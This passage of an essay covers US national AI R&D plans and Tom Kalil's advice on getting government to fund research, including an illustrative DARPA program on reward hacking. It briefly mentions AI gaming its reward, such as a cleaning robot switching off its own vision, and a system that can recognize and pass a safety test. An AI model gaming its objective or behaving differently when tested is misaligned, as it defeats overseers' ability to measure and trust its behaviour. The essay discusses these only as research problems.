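The second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 version. In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 29 April, NITRD asked how the government could rewrite "the previous administration's" plan so that it would secure American dominance in AI. The new plan would cover three to five years and follow the president's AI Action Plan. NITRD published *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) on 11 June.

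The argument for public funding was almost the same as in 2016. Officials wrote that industry prefers research with quick returns, so government should support work that serves national interests but may not soon be profitable. They suggested topics that had been in the plan from the start, such as the mathematical foundations of AI, new hardware, and how people work with AI.

The words "safety" and "ethics" do not appear in the request. The nearest topics are "AI standards, security and reliability" and systems that remain robust as conditions change. These cover part of the old Strategy 4, but not the problem of a reliable system with the wrong goal. The listed topics were only examples, and respondents could propose others, but the list still marks a clear change of emphasis from 2023, when managing risk came first.

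### Kalil's test of durability

In 2019 Kalil told Wiblin and Harris how he judged whether a policy would last. He imagined everyone affiliated with the current administration leaving, and asked what would happen the next day. A policy is safer if civil servants believe in it and will continue unless their new bosses tell them to stop. It is safer still if Congress has passed a law, since a new president can easily repeal an executive order. His examples were nanotechnology, climate policy and prizes. He did not apply the test to the R&D plan in that conversation, so the judgment that follows is not his.

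The plan has had good support among civil servants. Four of the 27 people on the 2023 writing team had also worked on the 2016 version: Faisal D'Souza of NITRD, Nikunj Oza of NASA, Craig Schlenoff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and David Kuehn of the Department of Transportation. These officials had carried the work through two changes of party in the White House, and after a third, D'Souza was the contact for the 2025 request.

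The law offers limited protection, because a new administration can keep the coordinating office but change its priorities. In the 2025 request, for example, officials kept the practice of writing a plan and the argument for public funding but left safety out of their suggested topics.

A new administration could keep the 2016 plan without spending money or giving any agency an order, so the plan's survival is weaker evidence of commitment than the survival of a funded program would be. Kalil's own example of a lasting policy was nanotechnology, which had received $23 billion by his count.

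## What Kalil has said about AI research and its effects on society

Nearly everything Kalil is known to have said about AI dates from after he left the White House. Any public remarks he made about it in 2016 are hard to find. For example, Felten and Lyons, not Kalil, wrote the September post on the public's comments. In August 2017 he sat on a US Chamber of Commerce panel in San Francisco about AI and government regulation. Eldred, who was in the audience, considered him the best qualified of the panelists in *Two different events, two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks*, but reported nothing he said. Eldred complained that the panel mixed superintelligence, automation and biased algorithms without explaining how they were related.

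Kalil's fullest statement is the interview that Wiblin and Harris published on 23 April 2019, when he was at Schmidt Futures. Many listeners were interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Much of the conversation was about how someone worried about the distant future could get officials to act, with AI as one of several examples.

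### What officials need to hear

People often came to Kalil's White House office to tell him their issue was important. He would agree and ask what they wanted him to do. They would say he should make it a priority, but many had no answer when he asked what that would look like. He told Wiblin that officials already have "a list of problems as long as your arm", so a warning on its own only adds to it.

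To get a better answer, he asked visitors to imagine that the president had offered to phone anyone on the planet for them, and to say whom to call and what to ask. The president could give orders to people in government and could challenge anyone else to help. In Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)* (2023), another podcast interview, he added follow-up questions, such as why that person would want to agree and who would be the best one to ask.

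Kalil told people entering AI policy that they could have some influence by saying AI deserved more attention, but would have more if they asked for something governments weren't already doing and knew what each agency could do. He said they also needed people who shared at least some of their beliefs among the officials who make decisions, the experts who advise those officials and the staff who carry out the decisions.

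Wiblin replied that effective altruists often hesitate to recommend any policy, because they can't predict its effects and fear that it will backfire. Kalil suggested starting with "no regrets" measures, a term from climate policy for steps that make sense however the future turns out. His AI example was to train more people who know both AI and policy, and he found it hard to imagine how that could be bad. He is probably right, but a measure chosen for its low risk may do little good, and he didn't estimate the benefit. He also spoke warmly of Georgetown University's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Jason Matheny, who had co-led the task force behind the R&D plan, was hiring for it.

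### Doubling spending on AI safety

Wiblin thought the public could picture an asteroid, and a missile to destroy it, much more easily than a danger from AI. He asked whether there was any shortcut to building broad public concern. Kalil thought there was. In his view, a critical mass of AI researchers could make a significant difference if they said the government should double its investment in AI safety, named research directions and gave the cost. They would need a champion inside government, but not a consensus in the field.

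Kalil's two conditions were that the request should not conflict badly with other things people value and should not cost tens of billions of dollars. Research funding can meet both conditions. Limits on what companies may build would be less likely to meet the first, because they put safety in conflict with profits and, for many officials, with national competitiveness. His argument is therefore less useful to someone who thinks the danger calls for regulation.

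Even the research request is harder to write than it sounds, because Kalil did not say how much the government was spending on AI safety in 2019, and the R&D plan had not broken down its total for AI. Researchers would have to decide what counts as safety research and find out which agencies were funding it before they could estimate the cost of doubling it.

### An example: research on reward hacking

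Suppose a group of researchers wants federal money to study reward hacking, as when the cleaning robot switches off its own vision. Kalil has not discussed this proposal, so the answers to his questions below are illustrative.

| Kalil's question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| What should the government do that it isn't doing now? | Pay for a four-year program to develop tests that catch reward hacking before anyone puts a system to use. |
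| Which agency could do it? | DARPA, whose projects last about that long. |
| Whom should the president call, and what should he ask? | A leading university researcher, to apply to run the program, and the head of the university, to allow four years' leave. |
| How could they make it easy to say yes? | The group drafts the research directions and budget in advance, so that the candidate has something to revise. |
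| Who would carry it out? | The new program manager, who would choose and oversee the research teams. |

The choice of DARPA follows from Kalil's account of how agencies decide what to fund. By his figures, DARPA had $3.5 billion a year and ended each project after about four years, so a quarter of its budget, or roughly $875 million, was available for new projects every year. The director does not necessarily choose these projects. Prospective program managers arrive with an idea and defend it against the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after a former director, such as what the project is trying to do, what limits current methods, and how DARPA would check for success. Kalil said the way to influence the agency is to find someone with world-class technical ability and a great idea who is willing to go to Washington for four years.

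The National Science Foundation supports whole fields indefinitely. It will not drop condensed matter physics for a year to make room for something else, so anyone who wants it to take up a new subject usually has to get it more money. For the reward hacking proposal, that would mean persuading the White House to put the money in the president's budget request and Congress to approve it. This is slower, but the foundation would probably support the field for decades once it adopted it, while the DARPA program would end on schedule.

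Kalil's own example for DARPA was research on engineered pathogens. He mentioned AI safety as one of the fields where someone seeking more research would need to know how agencies make decisions, but he didn't go through the steps for it.

People on short terms have influence at the foundation too, which also reduces the contrast between the two agencies. Kalil noted that a professor on loan from a university ran its computer science division, which had a budget of about $1 billion. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows such loans for up to four years from universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits. It doesn't cover employees of for-profit companies, where many AI safety researchers work, so those researchers would need a different hiring route.

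Kalil had used a version of this method during the Ebola outbreak. He recalled in Hear This Idea's *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, a podcast from 2024 or later, that DARPA program manager Dan Wattendorf had already briefed him on a project to cut the time needed to develop treatments for new diseases from years to months. When the White House was preparing an emergency request to Congress, Kalil asked Wattendorf whether he could use more money. The budget office told Kalil on a Friday that every agency it had consulted opposed the extra funding, but that it would include the money if they all agreed by Monday. Kalil and Wattendorf phoned the agencies and persuaded them.

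This is Kalil's own account of a success, but it helps explain why he wanted an insider as well as a good proposal. Wattendorf had the program, and Kalil knew the emergency request was coming. If an AI accident led to a similar request, an existing reward hacking program would be in a much better position than one researchers had yet to design.

### Algorithms and single measures

When Wiblin suggested that AI was already doing things people did not intend, Kalil preferred to talk about decisions driven by algorithms. He said the underlying problem was older than AI. Organizations get bad results when they pursue one measure to the exclusion of everything else. His example was Britain's National Health Service, which judged hospitals on how long patients waited. In his telling, waits did not get shorter, and ambulances instead drove patients around for longer so they would arrive at the right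 moment. He concluded that maximizing any objective, and "substituting that objective function for human judgment", can be a bad thing.

The ambulance crews gamed their target, but AI systems can do the same without anyone intending it. Like the crews, the cleaning robot improved its measured result without achieving what the target was meant to encourage. Kalil returned to the subject in 2023 with an example from schools. If officials judge teachers by how many students pass a test, he told Clearer Thinking, teachers may concentrate on students who are just short of passing. Students who are far behind then get less help, as do the most gifted, who will pass anyway.

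Kalil agreed with Wiblin that such present-day cases make it easier to win people over than talk of AI systems that might one day improve themselves repeatedly, which would seem more abstract. He did not say whether he thought such systems were likely or dangerous. Later events partly support his view about persuasion. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) found policymakers inclined to dismiss warnings about human extinction as overblown and speculative. But the same article notes that international AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 had focused on safety, so an abstract danger can get officials' attention for a while.

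Kalil said much less in these interviews about AI and jobs, the main subject of the administration's December 2016 report. The closest he came was in 2023, when he complained, without mentioning AI, that the Department of Labor had no research budget even though some large training programs left people worse off than if they had never enrolled. He wanted the department to be able to set goals such as raising the pay of workers without degrees by $20,000 or more in under six months.

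### Probable disasters first

Wiblin asked whether it was possible to build a public movement around the long-term future. Kalil said he would begin with problems that are both likely and serious, such as climate change, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and Alzheimer's disease. He thought governments were doing far too little about all three. He argued that working on them would "build up our civilizational muscle", and that society could then turn to unlikely but terrible dangers. Until climate change was under control, he wasn't sure he would alarm people about a solar storm that could knock out the power grid.

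Kalil said that "long-term" in science policy means about 20 years, and that officials find it hard to tell whether a decision will improve matters over several years, let alone a hundred.

Kalil himself sketched the well-known reply from effective altruists, that people choosing what to work on should ask how much difference one more person would make. That depends partly on how many people already work on the problem. If one field receives $10 billion a year and another $10 million, an extra $1 million would increase the first by 0.01 percent and the second by 10 percent. The smaller field probably also still has good projects that need money. Unlikely catastrophes tend to be the smaller field because few voters have lived through one, and an official who prepares for a disaster that never comes has nothing to show for it. Kalil accepted much of this, telling Wiblin and Harris that governments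 struggle with such risks and that an important problem may be nobody's responsibility.

The order he proposed is also a problem because climate change will take many decades to deal with, and a rare catastrophe could happen before then. If it were bad enough, there would be no second chance to prepare.

Kalil answered that he cared more about the total effort going into a problem than about where to send the next volunteer. If the world was doing too little about climate change, he did not want to steer anyone away from it. Scoring one cause 30 and another 27 struck him as "false exactitude". He added that he was not claiming that his view was right and the effective altruists' view was wrong. Part of the disagreement is about who is choosing. A president or a billionaire can increase the total effort, but a graduate with only one career has to pick a cause, and the number of people already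 working on each is a good reason to choose one over another.

Kalil has been more willing to work on unlikely risks than his advice about movements suggests. After reading about asteroids that might hit the Earth, he worked with NASA's leaders to get the agency to do more about them. The public was not demanding this, but it fit NASA's mission, and the agency's deputy administrator, Lori Garver, was already interested. He also suggested preparing for natural disease outbreaks, which happen regularly, in ways that would help against the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen.

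The equivalent for AI would be to fix the faults of existing systems and hope the methods apply to later ones, which is close to what the October report advised. This works if the later problems resemble the earlier ones, but a test for reward hacking in a cleaning robot might fail on a system that can recognize the test.

Kalil never said how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. Someone who thinks one is probable could accept his order of priorities and still put AI safety near the top.

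### Datasets and AI for science

Since 2023 Kalil has talked mostly about using AI to speed up research. The example he hopes to see repeated is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. He told Clearer Thinking that AlphaFold 2 first needed a well-defined problem, a large public dataset, and a benchmark for comparing methods. Scientists had been contributing to the dataset, the Protein Data Bank, for decades. A DeepMind team of 18 then built the system using a great deal of computing power. Kalil wanted to know whether protein folding was a special case or whether funders could deliberately create the same conditions in chemistry, materials science and other fields.

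Kalil thought that researchers weren't looking for the next dataset that would transform their field because they saw no way to pay for it. In his view, they considered only the data they could already get or could collect with an ordinary grant. He thought a philanthropist could change that by credibly promising to fund the best proposals. He also wanted money for cheaper ways to collect data and for "self-driving labs", in which a machine learning system analyzes each result and helps choose the next experiment.

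Kalil told Hear This Idea that existing grants for medium-sized projects are poorly suited to this work. He said a typical center grant might go to 20 lead researchers at three universities, who each feel entitled to 5 percent of the money and do more or less what they would have done anyway. That is a poor way to build one large, consistent dataset. He favored adding focused research organizations, which are nonprofits with a chief executive and a single technical goal. At Schmidt Futures, he had helped Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at DeepMind, develop the idea, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt funded two such organizations.

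Later in the same interview, the economist Matt Clancy asked Kalil how government, companies and philanthropy should divide the work on AI. Kalil talked about AI for science, where he thought the government was underfunding shared resources such as datasets. He did not discuss whether the government should regulate AI companies or pay for safety research.

His plan also depends on the kind of single measure he had warned about. He praised what the Stanford professor David Donoho calls the common task framework, in which everyone works on the same problem with the same data and a public leaderboard shows who is ahead. Participants can game a leaderboard too. In protein folding the risk is limited, because scientists can check predictions against structures determined by experiment. AI safety has no equally clear test of success, so systems that only look safe could rank highly. Kalil made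 a related point in 2019, when he said that prizes work only where the sponsor can define a clear finish line.

### His statements of 2025 and 2026

The federal government has since taken up AI for science on a larger scale. According to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), a presidential order of 24 November 2025 set up the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the department to speed up discovery with AI.

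On 4 May 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy announced a fund for open source scientific software, which anyone may use and modify. Speaking for the organization in the announcement, *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery*, Kalil called such software "foundational to modern science" and asked more philanthropists to join. He also endorsed a proposal in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Unlocking the AI for Science Revolution* for laboratory equipment that robots and software could operate. A press release, reposted by Q92.3 as *$268 million raised for its programs and funds*, quotes him as saying that there is plenty of capital for the world's biggest problems but "a shortage of institutions that can deploy it effectively".

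Kalil's most detailed recent contribution is the set of questions he asked Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind in an interview for Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science*, probably from mid-2026. They discussed a new funding strategy and a $30 million competition. Kalil worried that people would dismiss AlphaFold as a stroke of luck, since the Protein Data Bank dates from 1971. Chou thought other fields could repeat its success, especially those with plenty of data that nobody had yet combined. Kalil also asked how to verify promising AI predictions experimentally. Chou said that experiments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and she raised the practical safety concern that an AI system's early error can spread into the design of experiments and even into clinical decisions.

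None of these statements is about catastrophic risk from AI or federal spending on AI safety. They show what Kalil now works on, but not whether he still holds the views he gave in 2019, when self-improving AI was a more distant prospect. He may also have discussed the subject somewhere less prominent.
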